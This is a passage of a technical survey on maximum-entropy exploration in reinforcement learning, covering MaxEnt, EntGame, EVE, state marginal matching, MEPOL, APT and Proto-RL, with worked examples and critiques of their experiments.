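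These agents minimised a smoothed version of KL(u ‖ d), the divergence from uniform visits u to the agent's visits d, rather than maximising entropy, which is equivalent to minimising KL(d ‖ u). The resulting reward is proportional to 1/(d(s) + σ). When a state's share of visits falls to a tenth of its former size, the entropy reward rises by 2.3 nats, but this reward becomes about ten times as large if σ is small compared with d(s). Hazan and colleagues chose it because it pushes the agent towards new states more aggressively.

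They report that in each simulation the agent learned to reach the accessible states within a few rounds, and the entropy of its visits rose steadily. They compared it only with an agent that acted at random. In their slides, they describe the entropy as saturating, or levelling off, after a few iterations. For Ant, they also counted the distinct positions on the ground that the robot visited, averaged over 20 training runs. This number grew as they added policies to the mixture, although every test was the same length.

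In the Ant experiment, the entropy score could level off because of the density estimator's grid or the sample size, even if the robot still had new ground to walk on. The robot walks on an infinite plane, but the estimator divided each horizontal coordinate into 16 bins between −12 and 12, with no separate cells for places farther out. It also compressed the other 27 state variables into five random combinations with 15 bins each, giving 16² × 15⁵ cells in total, or about 194 million. Each estimate used ten runs of 10,000 steps, which can visit at most 100,000 cells. Entropy computed directly from those visits therefore could not exceed 11.5 nats, compared with 19.1 for even coverage of the whole grid.

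The proofs don't apply to these experiments because the planners were neural networks, which aren't guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy. Hazan and colleagues call the results preliminary. They are good evidence that the procedure works with ordinary deep reinforcement learning, but they don't establish how close the agents came to the entropy ceiling.

### Fewer episodes

Later algorithms need far fewer episodes. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game between a forecaster and a sampler. The forecaster assigns a probability p to every state-action pair, and the sampler chooses a policy and receives a reward of log(1/p) for each pair it visits. The forecaster minimises the sampler's expected reward by predicting the true distribution of its visits, and that reward then equals the distribution's entropy. The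 value of the game is therefore the maximum entropy.

EntGame plays this game for a fixed number of episodes. The forecaster predicts from past visit counts and adds one imaginary visit to each pair, which keeps the rewards finite without a separate smoothing step. The sampler plans with those rewards plus a bonus for uncertain transitions, runs one episode, and updates the counts. The output is again a mixture of all the policies used. EntGame needs fewer episodes than MaxEnt because it uses the running average of all its visits instead of making a new, precise estimate for an individual policy in every round.

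In the table, T is the number of steps in an episode. Tiapkin and colleagues converted the MaxEnt rate to this setting by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with T and allowing the transition probabilities to change from step to step.

| Algorithm | Entropy it maximises | Episodes needed, apart from constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | visits | T⁴N²A/ε³ + N³/ε⁶ |
| EntGame | visits | T⁴N²A/ε² + TNA/ε |
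| RegEntGame | visits | T²NA/ε² + T⁸N⁴A/ε |
| UCBVI-Ent | trajectories | T³NA/ε² + T³N²A/ε |
| RL-Explore-Ent | trajectories | T⁸N⁴A/ε |

RegEntGame is a version of EntGame that also rewards the sampler for random actions. The leading term in the number of episodes it needs is proportional to N, whereas for reward-free exploration, which requires learning the environment well enough to plan for any later reward, the number grows with N². Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that maximising visitation entropy is statistically easier. This fits the TEST and RANDOM example, in which an agent could cover the states evenly without learning the hidden fact.

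RegEntGame's bound has a large second term, so it is smaller than EntGame's only at extreme accuracy. With 31 states and episodes of 20 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, ε must be below about seven billionths of a nat. Nobody would train an agent to that precision, so EntGame has the more useful guarantee. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open the minimum number of episodes needed, but they conjecture that a number proportional to 1/ε is enough for visitation entropy.

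### Entropy of visits and entropy of paths

The two objectives in the table can favour very different behaviour. Tiapkin and colleagues define visitation entropy as the sum, over the steps of an episode, of the entropy of the agent's state-action distribution at that step. Hazan and colleagues first average the distributions over time and then take the entropy. For example, if an agent walks clockwise around a ring of four rooms from a fixed start, its position and action at each step are certain, so every step has zero entropy. Over four steps, however, it spends equal time in each room, so the averaged distribution has an entropy of log 4. Tiapkin and colleagues prefer their definition when transitions depend on the step, and describe how to adapt EntGame to the averaged one.

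Trajectory entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's whole sequence of states and actions is. If movement is deterministic, each sequence of actions produces one path, so the policy that maximises trajectory entropy chooses every action uniformly at random. Such an agent may cover its surroundings poorly. A random walker needs on the order of L² steps to cross a corridor of L cells, while an agent that keeps going in one direction needs only L. If movement is partly random, trajectory entropy also rewards actions with unpredictable results.

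In return, trajectory entropy is easier to optimise. It is a sum of per-step rewards that don't depend on how often the agent visits a state, so dynamic programming can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the episode. Tiapkin and colleagues also show that the policy's shortfall is proportional to the square of the error in its estimated values. To keep the shortfall to about ε, the agent therefore only needs to estimate the values to within about √ε, which it can do in a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε.

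An experiment compared trajectory entropy with visitation entropy on Double Chain, a line of 31 states where a move goes in the wrong direction 10 percent of the time. Over 100,000 samples, the policy with the highest trajectory entropy behaved almost exactly like random action, while the one with the highest visitation entropy visited states most evenly. UCBVI-Ent, which maximises trajectory entropy, covered the line more evenly than its objective requires because it adds bonuses for rarely tried actions. For exploration, the faster rate of the trajectory methods is therefore not a good reason to choose them unless such bonuses produce the coverage.

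### Finding the policy from eigenvectors

All these methods run policies to find out which states they visit. Adamczyk and colleagues avoid this with EVE (EigenVector-based Exploration), which computes the policy directly from the transition matrix. This policy maximises the long-run entropy of state-action pairs.

EVE first solves an easier problem that includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. For a fixed reward, earlier work had shown that this problem reduces to finding two eigenvectors, u and v, of a matrix that combines the transitions, the reference policy and the reward. The best policy is proportional to π₀(a | s) · u(s, a), and the share of time it spends in each pair is u(s, a) · v(s, a). Adamczyk and colleagues set the reward to −log(u · v), so that it always matches the visits of the policy it produces. They then eliminate v, which leaves an equation for u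 alone. In its simplest form, each update sets

u(s, a)² = (average of u over the pairs that can follow) ÷ (sum of 1/u over the pairs that can lead here, weighted by their probability of doing so).

A pair gets a high value if it leads to valuable places and the pairs leading to it also have high values. If every state has as many moves leading into it as out of it, and π₀ chooses actions uniformly, then u is the same everywhere. EVE then returns the random policy, which already covers all pairs evenly. It departs from random action only where the environment's layout would make random coverage uneven.

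The penalty still pulls the solution towards π₀. EVE removes this bias by solving again with the policy it has just found as the new reference policy. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that entropy never falls from one solution to the next. They also prove that, for a fixed reference policy, the updates converge to a unique solution, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor over each fixed number of updates.

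Besides deterministic movement and the other earlier conditions, EVE needs a complete transition matrix, including which moves lead into each state. An agent without one would have to explore to learn it, which is the problem the episode counts above measure. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest learning such a model during training, and note that handling random movement would require a further loop of computation.

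Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE on CliffWorld, a grid where the agent moves in four directions and returns to the start if it steps off a cliff. They compared it with MaxEnt and with several methods that repeatedly run a policy, measure its visit distribution d and reset the rewards to −log d. These repeated-measurement methods oscillated, so the researchers had to change the rewards gradually and start each round from the previous solution. Over five runs, EVE reached an entropy close to the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs. It took fewer iterations than the other methods, which all ended with lower entropy.

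The comparison favours EVE in two ways. It scores long-run entropy, which EVE optimises directly, while MaxEnt and several other methods use discounting. It also counts sweeps of computation rather than time in the environment. EVE is an efficient way to plan coverage on a known deterministic map, and it avoids MaxEnt's growing store of policies. The experiment doesn't test whether EVE would help an agent without a map.

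### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

*Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantees to a broad class of concave objectives in finite environments with unknown transitions, even when the objective changes from one episode to the next. Its algorithm adds exploration bonuses to the objective's slope and changes the policy gradually. The agent's total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average shortfall per episode. The theorem requires the slope to be bounded, so entropy still needs smoothing.

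*Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) splits the work among several agents by running Frank–Wolfe updates in parallel, and proves a faster convergence rate, with a scaling factor of one over the number of agents. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) applies Frank–Wolfe to the agent's accumulated visits instead of a stored mixture. The agent follows each new policy for a while, then recomputes the slope from everything it has visited so far. If the transitions are known, the agent's accumulated visits converge to the best distribution, which is a stronger guarantee than even coverage on average over separate runs.

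*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) questions whether entropy is the right objective for an agent that wants to learn how its environment works. It cites an earlier result that exploration by maximum entropy needs a number of samples that grows with N⁵. Its own starting point is a log-barrier objective, which in its usual form is the sum of log d over all state-action pairs. This is close to the objective that Hazan and colleagues used in their experiments. If d\* is the best distribution for this sum and M is the number of pairs, the slope test for an optimum gives

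Σ d′(s, a) / d\*(s, a) ≤ M

for every achievable distribution d′. No policy can therefore visit any pair more than M times as often as the best one does, so hard-to-reach pairs get a guaranteed minimum of attention. The paper also replaces Frank–Wolfe with an online algorithm, which it finds reduces the number of samples considerably.

Most of these guarantees apply to a mixture or an average of policies, and the last policy trained may be much worse. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) raises this problem for exploration under safety or resource limits. An average can satisfy a limit even if some of its policies violate it badly.

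Large state spaces remain the hardest case. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Pure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, optimise a dual form of the objective and prove that their method reaches the global optimum with neural networks. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that a limited number of known features determine the transition probabilities. The agent only has to learn how the features combine, so the number of features replaces the number of states in the bound. If the agent collects new data for every policy, the number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁴. Reusing old data reduces this to 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the class of policies.

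For entropy, that independence from the number of states holds only at a fixed level of smoothing. Lin and colleagues add a constant τ to every share, which gives a smoothness constant of 1/τ. As the number of states grows, a fixed τ eventually becomes much larger than the share each state would have under even coverage. To keep the score close to true entropy, τ has to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of state-action pairs, so the bound again depends on the size of the environment through the smoothness constant.

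## What does state marginal matching add?

MaxEnt pushes an agent towards even coverage of every state it can reach. A designer may want a more selective agent, such as a robot arm that tries many positions for a block but seldom knocks it off the table. State marginal matching (Lee and colleagues) lets the designer choose a target distribution over states, p\*, and trains the agent so that the distribution of states it visits matches p\*. "State marginal" is another name for the state-visitation distribution d, here measured over an episode of fixed length.

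### From a target to a reward

The agent minimises the divergence of its visits from the target, KL(d ‖ p\*). Expanding the logarithm shows that this is the same as maximising

Σ d(s) · log p\*(s) + H(d).

The sum draws the agent towards states with high probability under the target, and the entropy term spreads out its visits. Without the entropy term, the agent would seek out the target's most probable state. If the target is uniform, the sum is the same for every policy, so the objective reduces to maximum state entropy.

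Both terms are averages over d, so together they give a reward for each visit:

r(s) = log p\*(s) − log d(s).

The reward is positive in states the agent visits less often than the target specifies, and negative in states it visits more often. Suppose the target for four states is 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, and the agent currently visits all four equally. A visit to the first state earns log(0.7/0.25), or 1.03, and a visit to any other earns −0.92. An ordinary reinforcement learner would treat these rewards as fixed and move to the first state for good. But d would then be 1 in that state, so each visit there would earn log 0.7, or −0.36. When the agent matches the target exactly, the reward is zero in every state.

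An exact match may be impossible, because the flow constraints still apply. In the four-leaf hub, a uniform target assigns a fifth of the visits to each state, but the agent has to spend half its time in the hub, so the lowest divergence it can reach is 0.22 nats. If a policy is expected to visit a state with p\* = 0 at all, the divergence is infinite. A designer who cares only about the leaves must therefore still give the hub some probability, or every policy will have infinite divergence and the objective can't be used to rank them.

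### Choosing the target

Lee and colleagues suggest giving dangerous states a low probability in the target distribution, or learning the distribution from human preferences. *SMM IRL*, a later paper on learning rewards from target distributions, lists other options, including a uniform density for exploration and a bell curve centred on a goal.

If the agent will later have to find a goal, and the designer knows how likely each goal is, one might use those probabilities as the target. Lee and colleagues derive a different answer, in which the target is proportional to their square root. They consider one random moment from each episode, and ask how many episodes the agent needs on average before that moment falls on the goal. Take two possible goals with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and let the agent spend a share x of its time at the likelier one. The expected number of episodes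 is

0.8/x + 0.2/(1 − x).

Copying the goal probabilities takes 2 episodes on average, and so does an even split. The square-root rule gives shares of two thirds and one third, and takes 1.8 episodes.

Lee and colleagues present this as a proof that the policy is optimal for a class of goal-reaching tasks. But the rule minimises an upper bound on the search time, because the agent may also reach the goal at some other moment in the episode. For example, an agent with time to visit both places in every episode always finds the goal in the first episode, whichever target distribution it trained on.

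### A game between a policy and a density model

The agent doesn't know d and has to estimate it with a density model q. If q replaces d in the reward, the policy's average reward becomes

Σ d(s) · (log p\*(s) − log q(s)) = −KL(d ‖ p\*) + KL(d ‖ q).

Lee and colleagues treat training as a two-player zero-sum game. The density player minimises the average reward by setting q = d, which makes the last term vanish. The policy player chooses the policy that gets the highest average reward against this reply, which is the one with the smallest KL(d ‖ p\*). The proof assumes that the density model can represent every policy's state distribution exactly. EntGame later used the same kind of game, between a forecaster and a sampler, to maximise visitation entropy.

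The obvious way to play is greedy alternation, which repeatedly fits the density model to the current policy and then trains the policy against that model. Suppose an agent spends each episode in either the left or the right region, and the target is 75 percent left and 25 percent right. The first policy goes left. The density model then puts its probability on the left, so the right region gets a high reward. The next policy goes right, the model shifts its probability there, and the left region gets the high reward. The policies keep switching indefinitely, and each visits only one region.

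Fictitious play, a method from 1951, has each player respond to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Here the density model fits the pooled visits of all past policies. The agent then goes left when the left region's share of past visits is below 75 percent, and right when it is above. At exactly 75 percent both regions give the same reward, and in this table the agent goes left.

| Round | Greedy policy | Average share on the left so far (percent) | Fictitious-play policy | Average share on the left so far (percent) |
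|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 100 | left | 100 |
| 2 | right | 50 | right | 50 |
| 3 | left | 67 | left | 67 |
| 4 | right | 50 | left | 75 |
| 5 | left | 60 | left | 80 |
| 6 | right | 50 | right | 67 |
| 7 | left | 57 | left | 71 |
| 8 | right | 50 | left | 75 |

Under fictitious play, each policy still visits one region, but the average of the policies approaches the target. The solution is therefore a mixture of all past policies, not the last one.

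Lee and colleagues also recommend this averaging for older exploration methods that alternate greedily, since their policies may visit every state during training even if the final policy doesn't. But in the example, the greedy policies average 50 percent on the left, which would be right for a uniform target but is wrong for this one. To match this target, the density model has to account for past policies as well.

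*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) restates Robinson's classical 1951 result that the average strategies converge to a solution in a two-player zero-sum game with a finite table of payoffs. Lee and colleagues describe this as convergence in finite time, but Robinson proved only that the averages approach a solution ever more closely. The result also doesn't cover neural networks that find approximate best responses.

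State marginal matching is closely related to MaxEnt. Zahavy and colleagues show that the game is equivalent to Frank–Wolfe when the policy player always finds the best response and the other player uses the slope of the objective at the average of past visits. In Frank–Wolfe, greedy alternation corresponds to giving the newest policy a weight of 1 and discarding the rest. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) reports that a weight of 1 can also make the iterations diverge in mean-field games, while weights that shrink as 1/k make them converge in a class of these games. For such a class, *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2021) proves that the remaining gap after k rounds is at most proportional to log(k)/k.

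Lee and colleagues departed from the theory in two ways. Full fictitious play would average the density models as well as the policies, but they used only the latest density model, fitted to stored states from earlier policies. They also drew recent policies more often than early ones. Drawing uniformly from all past policies worked less well, possibly because the early ones had trained too little. For the main robot-arm experiment, they drew from ten saved policies, with recent ones exponentially more likely.

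Mutti and colleagues argue that a mixture of policies is unsuitable for tasks without episodes, because the agent has no natural point at which to draw another policy.

### Several policies and a discriminator

A large environment may be easier to cover if several policies divide it between them. In the extended method, SM4, a label z tells the agent which of n policies to follow. If p(z) is the probability of drawing policy z and d_z its visitation distribution, Bayes' rule gives d(s) = d_z(s) · p(z) / p(z | s), where p(z | s) is the probability that a visit to s came from policy z. Substituting this into the reward gives

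r_z(s) = log p\*(s) − log d_z(s) + log p(z | s) − log p(z).

Each policy gets a higher reward in states that are more probable under the target distribution, that the policy has seldom visited, and that the other policies seldom visit. SM4 estimates p(z | s) with a discriminator, a network trained to predict from a state which policy was running.

The last two terms are already familiar from skill discovery, in which an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours without rewards. The best-known example, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), maximises the mutual information between state and label, which measures how much a visited state reveals about the policy that led there. Since

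H(d) = (average entropy of each policy's visits) + (mutual information),

Lee and colleagues conclude that skill discovery almost performs distribution matching but leaves out one term.

The missing term can matter a great deal. Suppose two policies share four states. If one always stays in the first state and the other in the second, observing the state identifies the policy, and the mutual information is at its maximum of 0.693 nats. It is also 0.693 if each policy covers two states of its own. But the state entropy is 0.693 in the first case and 1.386 in the second, so only SM4 scores the wider coverage higher. *APS* (2021) instead writes mutual information as the state entropy minus the entropy within each skill, but this doesn't remove the tie. Zahavy and colleagues add that maximising mutual information is not a convex problem, so the usual guarantees don't apply.

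Lee and colleagues tested the terms separately in a simulation with three long hallways leading out from a central point. Removing either the state-entropy term or the discriminator term reduced exploration considerably, and removing the state-entropy term reduced it more.

### The grid world with a noisy state

The simplest state marginal matching experiment used a grid of two crossing hallways, small enough that every model could be computed exactly. The crossing was a "noisy TV" state, where the randomness of the agent's movements could be varied. Agents that seek prediction errors may linger there because the outcomes remain surprising.

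Lee and colleagues compared state marginal matching under a uniform target with four alternatives: rewards for errors in predicting the next state, rewards for errors in inferring the last action, a bonus based on visit counts, and a reward for random actions. The agent trained with state marginal matching visited states nearly uniformly, while the others favoured a noisy state. Its state entropy stayed high at every noise level, whereas that of the agent rewarded for errors in inferring actions fell as the noise increased.

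Without historical averaging, the policy and the density model oscillated between the left and right halves of the grid, as in the two-region example. Since every model was exact, approximation errors in neural networks can't explain the oscillation.

### Fetch and D'Claw

Fetch is a simulated robot arm with a gripper and a block on a table. An episode lasts 50 steps, or less if the block falls off. The target spread the block evenly over the table, gave low probability to states where it had fallen, and favoured small movements and positions with the gripper near the block. According to the description, a dropped block lowers the log-probability by 20, which makes such a state about 500 million times less likely under the target. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.)

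All the exploration methods received this preference as a reward, so state marginal matching had no extra information about the table. They all used the same learner, soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards random actions and was also tested alone as a baseline. After a million training steps, Lee and colleagues divided the positions of the gripper and block into small cells and measured the entropy of visits to them. State marginal matching reached an entropy at least as high as every other method's, over four or five training runs.

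Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is "somewhat unfair", because it scores the methods on state entropy, which theirs maximises. They also chose each method's settings by that score. The result is good evidence that the method optimises its objective on this robot, but not that state entropy is the right measure of exploration.

A variant with a target that favoured the left half of the table tested the matching more directly. State marginal matching came about twice as close to the target as SAC, but no closer than the count-based method, and neither method matched the target exactly. The tie is not surprising, because the two methods had nearly the same objective. The count-based method added a bonus, −log of the estimated visit frequency, to a reward that already encoded the target.

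D'Claw is a real three-fingered hand that turns a knob, and its target was uniform over the knob's angles. The researchers trained each method five times in simulation and ran every resulting policy for 100 episodes on the physical hand. With state marginal matching, the hand made more rotations in total and reached more extreme angles than with the other methods. They tested the differences from SAC for statistical significance:

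| Measure on the physical hand | p-value against SAC |
|---|---|
| Total number of rotations | 0.046 |
| Farthest clockwise angle | 0.019 |
| Farthest counter-clockwise angle | 0.001 |

These measures depend less on the training objective than entropy does, and the policies had to work outside the simulator. But there were only five runs, and the tests were one-sided. A Bonferroni correction for three tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and only the last result is significant at that level. The p-values also provide no evidence about the gap between state marginal matching and the other exploration methods.

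Lee and colleagues also trained directly on the hand for 100,000 steps, about nine hours. The agent turned the knob through a wider range than SAC did, and the range grew during training.

The density estimates make it harder to relate these results to the theory. On both robots, the density model was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and reconstructs it, and the reward grew with the reconstruction error. The researchers multiplied this term by 250 for D'Claw and by 1 for Fetch. In the exact objective, a weight of c on the entropy term changes the ideal distribution from p\* to one proportional to p\* raised to the power 1/c, which is much flatter when c is large. A reconstruction error has no fixed scale, so it is hard to say which distribution the D'Claw agent was matching.

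### Searching for unknown goals

The most useful test was whether an exploration policy could help with a new task. On Fetch, the researchers picked a hidden target position uniformly over the table and counted how many episodes the agent needed to move the block there. State marginal matching and SM4 had a success rate 20 percent higher than the next best method, ICM, which gives a curiosity bonus for prediction errors. They also reached ICM's level in a quarter as many episodes.

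Most of that advantage seems to come from historical averaging. Without it, state marginal matching did about as well as ICM, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice between a density model and a prediction error matters less than averaging. Averaging also raised the state entropy of the older methods. A mixture of policies suits repeated search because an agent that fails with one policy may draw another in the next episode and push the block somewhere else. Using more policies in SM4 also helped, but less so when averaging was already used.

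The test provides less evidence about other kinds of tasks. Its goals were spread evenly over the same table that the agent's target covered, so the designer had guessed the future tasks correctly. An agent with a poorly chosen target might do worse than one that explored without a target.

### Later work

Mutti and colleagues tried to include state marginal matching in their comparison of exploration methods but could not get it to do significantly better than random behaviour. They left it out for that reason, and because they considered its difference from MaxEnt to be "merely in the implementation". They also object that density models become hard to fit as the number of state variables grows, which is plausible even though they were promoting a competing method.

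*URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train without rewards before learning a task, also reports weak results for state marginal matching. After 100,000 frames of pre-training, the method scored 24 at making a simulated walker flip and 23 at making it walk, while the baseline learner DrQ-v2 scored 81 and 141. Some other methods did just as badly after this short pre-training, so the low scores may partly reflect a slow start.

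*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) kept the target distribution but looked for a reward function that would lead an agent to match it. A fixed reward can't generally do this for an ordinary learner. The workshop version, *SMM IRL*, uses learners that are also rewarded for random actions, so their best policy can be random even when the reward is fixed. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar game outside exploration, setting a policy against a distribution over answers to fine-tune language models.

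*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) used the version of state marginal matching with several policies to collect training data for a safety method. The simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting a block, and the data had to include both successes and collisions. With four policies and four million steps, one policy learned to reach the goal, though it had trouble stopping there, and all four produced collisions from random starting points. The researchers had to add a penalty for collisions and a bonus for reaching the goal, because with the target alone the agent got stuck on the block.

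The safety method learned more slowly from this data than from a hand-written controller's demonstrations, but it estimated more accurately where the agent could safely go. When Quessy and colleagues tried 16 and 64 policies, training took too long to be useful, even though the agent's state had only two coordinates.

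## How do APT and Proto-RL reward coverage when the agent sees only images?

Most of the methods so far estimate how often the agent visits each state, either by counting visits on a grid or by fitting a density model. Neither works well on images. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common size in this research, has 21,168 numbers, and two views of the same scene almost never agree in all of them. If an agent collects 10,000 images, they will usually all be different, so the entropy of its counts will be log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, whether it crossed a maze or stood in a corner while the shadows moved.

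APT and the later Proto-RL reward the agent for reaching states far from others it has seen, so they do not need a density model. Such a model would have to learn which differences between images matter. In *Behavior From the Void*, which introduced APT, Liu and Abbeel pre-trained an agent on images with a count-based bonus and found that it did no better afterwards than one that started from scratch. They suspect this was because density is hard to model at the level of pixels.

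### Entropy from the distances between neighbours

The idea is that samples lie close together where a distribution is dense and far apart where it is thin. Take N sampled points, and let Rᵢ be the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius Rᵢ around the point, with volume Vᵢ, contains about k of the N points, so the density there is roughly k / (N · Vᵢ). Putting this estimate in place of the density in the definition of entropy gives

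Ĥ = − (1/N) · Σᵢ log( k / (N · Vᵢ) ) + log k − ψ(k).

The last two terms, where ψ is the digamma function, correct a bias that depends only on k. In n dimensions, Vᵢ is a constant times Rᵢⁿ, so apart from constants the estimate is n times the average of log Rᵢ. An agent can therefore raise it by moving its samples farther from their neighbours. With enough random samples, the estimate approaches the true entropy.

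For example, if five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour. On a line, the ball around a point is an interval of length 2Rᵢ, which is 2 here for k = 1. The estimated density at each point is therefore 1/(5 × 2), or 0.1. The estimated entropy is −ln 0.1 plus the correction for k = 1, or 2.303 + 0.577 = 2.88 nats.

If the points move to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4, the four crowded points each have a nearest neighbour at distance 0.1 and an estimated density of 1, so they contribute nothing because log 1 = 0. The lone point has its nearest neighbour at distance 3.7, an estimated density of 0.027 and a contribution of 3.61. The average is 0.72, and the estimated entropy is 1.30 nats. The estimator ranks the two sets correctly, but its values are inaccurate with so few points. The even set scores 2.88, although no distribution on a stretch of length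 4 can have an entropy above log 4, or 1.39. Its score is too high because the correction assumes randomly scattered points, which usually have closer neighbours than evenly spaced ones.

### MEPOL: fresh samples from the current policy

Mutti and colleagues used this estimator in MEPOL (Maximum Entropy POLicy optimization), which works from state variables such as positions and joint angles. MEPOL runs the current policy for several episodes of T steps and treats every visited state as a point. It estimates entropy from these points, then adjusts the policy to increase the estimate.

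To find that direction, MEPOL predicts how the estimate would change under a slightly different policy by reweighting the existing points. If the new policy is twice as likely to take the actions that led to a state, the weight of that state doubles relative to the others. The reweighted estimate is still correct in the limit of many samples, but its variance can become large as the two policies become more different. MEPOL therefore stops adjusting the policy once the divergence between the old and new state distributions reaches a set limit, then discards the points and collects new ones.

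This procedure stays close to the true objective because the points come from the policy that MEPOL is improving. It also produces a single policy rather than a mixture. Mutti and colleagues compared MEPOL with MaxEnt over eight runs per environment. They measured entropy with their own nearest-neighbour estimator and on a two-dimensional grid, which is the fairer test because MEPOL optimises the nearest-neighbour score. On the grid, the Ant robot reached 3.67 with MEPOL, 1.92 with MaxEnt and 1.86 with random actions. Humanoid reached 1.92, 0.96 and 0.84 respectively.

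The learned policies were also a good starting point for later tasks with sparse rewards. An Ant that began upside down could right itself without further training, and Humanoid learned to stand up. Agents that started from random policies found these tasks extremely hard. The choice of T mattered in a grid world with four rooms, where a policy trained with T = 200 steps kept to easily reached places when it ran for longer.

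In MEPOL, the designer chooses which state variables to use when measuring distance. For Humanoid, it used 24 of the 47: the body's position, orientation and joint angles. Mutti and colleagues note that straight-line distance worked well there but that images might need a more carefully chosen measure. A slight camera movement may change thousands of pixel values even though the robot hasn't moved.

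### APT: distances in a learned representation

APT (Active Pre-Training) measures distances between learned summaries of images. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the agent's recent frames into 15 numbers, and a tanh function squashes each number to between −1 and 1. (A table of settings in the appendix lists 5 outputs instead of 15.)

Contrastive learning trains the encoder. For each image in a batch, the program makes two copies, each slightly shifted and with its colours changed. Training pulls the representations of the two copies together and pushes those of different images apart. The encoder learns to ignore small shifts and changes of colour, but this training doesn't teach it which other differences matter for control.

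APT stores the agent's experience in a replay buffer, a memory of past transitions. At each training step it draws a random batch from the buffer, 512 transitions in the robot experiments, and encodes the states. Each state z then earns

r = log( 1 + (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖ⁿ ),

where the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours zⱼ in the batch and n is the number of encoder outputs. The exponent n comes from the volume of the ball. Liu and Abbeel average over all k neighbours because this proved more stable than using only the k-th, and they tried values of 3, 5 and 10 for k. Adding 1 inside the logarithm keeps the reward finite when two encoded states coincide. APT finally divides the reward by a running mean of past rewards to keep its scale steady, which also hides any general fall in the distances. An ordinary learner for image-based control, DrQ, then maximises the result.

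The added 1 has a large effect in 15 dimensions. The table shows the reward when all k neighbours are at the same distance. The "Exact" column gives the entropy estimator's term without its constants, and the last column leaves out the exponent, as several later versions of APT do.

| Distance to neighbours | Exact: 15 · log(distance) | APT as published, n = 15 | APT without the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
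| 0.5 | −10.40 | 0.00003 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | −1.58 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 1.1 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 10.40 | 10.40 | 1.10 |

Above a distance of 1, the published reward soon nearly matches the exact term. Below 1, it is close to zero, so the agent gains almost nothing by moving from a very crowded place to a slightly less crowded one. Whether this matters depends on how far apart the encoder places neighbouring states.

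APT also measures the entropy of the representation, which isn't the same as the entropy of the states. An encoder can increase the distances between representations without any change in the agent's behaviour. It can also make two states look identical, so the agent gets no extra reward for visiting both. Because the encoder keeps learning, the reward for the same state changes during training, which Liu and Abbeel mention as one of the method's difficulties.

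APT departs from the true objective most importantly by measuring past experience instead of the current policy. As in the fictitious play of state marginal matching, the reward favours states that past policies rarely visited, so the newest policy may visit only part of the space. State marginal matching compensates by using a mixture of past policies, but APT keeps only the latest one, so even coverage in the buffer does not guarantee that the final policy covers states evenly.

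In the robot experiments, the buffer also held only 100,000 transitions from a run of 5 million steps. Once old experience has dropped out of it, a region the agent explored long ago can look new again.

In exchange, APT can reuse each stored transition many times and work with standard algorithms for learning from images. MEPOL has to collect new episodes after every round of policy updates, which would take a lot of interaction with the environment for an agent that must also learn visual features.

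### Proto-RL: prototypes and a balanced comparison set

*Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) identifies a circular problem in learning to explore from images. A useful encoder needs varied images to learn from, but the agent can collect varied images only if its encoder can already recognise new states. The paper's method, Proto-RL, trains the encoder together with 512 prototypes, which are points in the representation at the centres of groups of similar images.

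The encoder turns three consecutive frames into 128 numbers, and a small network then predicts how strongly the image belongs to each prototype. A slowly changing copy of the encoder provides the target by assigning the agent's next observation to the prototypes. States one step apart therefore tend to belong to the same prototypes. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm spreads each batch of target images equally over the prototypes, so the encoder can't meet the training goal by assigning every image to the same one.

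The prototypes also help choose which states Proto-RL compares with a new one. Yarats and colleagues object that APT's random batches give very noisy distances in newly discovered regions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 stored transitions come from a new region. In about 60 percent of random batches of 512, a state from that region would have no neighbour from it and would receive a large reward. In the other batches, its nearest neighbour could be very close.

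Proto-RL instead keeps a queue of 2,048 encoded images, four for each prototype. For every new batch, it samples one image per prototype, with images more similar to the prototype more likely to be chosen, then adds these to the queue and removes the oldest. The reward is the distance from the agent's next state to its third-nearest neighbour in the queue, with no logarithm or exponent.

The formula for the reward includes no normalisation, but the pseudocode in the appendix scales every embedding to length one before measuring distances. The reward therefore cannot exceed 2, the distance between opposite points on a sphere of radius one. Without this scaling, the reward would have no upper limit.

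Leaving out the logarithm changes the objective only modestly. In n dimensions, the distance to the k-th neighbour is roughly proportional to the density d(s) raised to the power −1/n. If the comparison set came from the policy's own visits, the average reward would be roughly proportional to ∫ d(s)^(1 − 1/n) ds. On a bounded space, even coverage maximises this integral, just as it maximises entropy. When the environment doesn't allow even coverage, the two objectives can still have different optimal policies.

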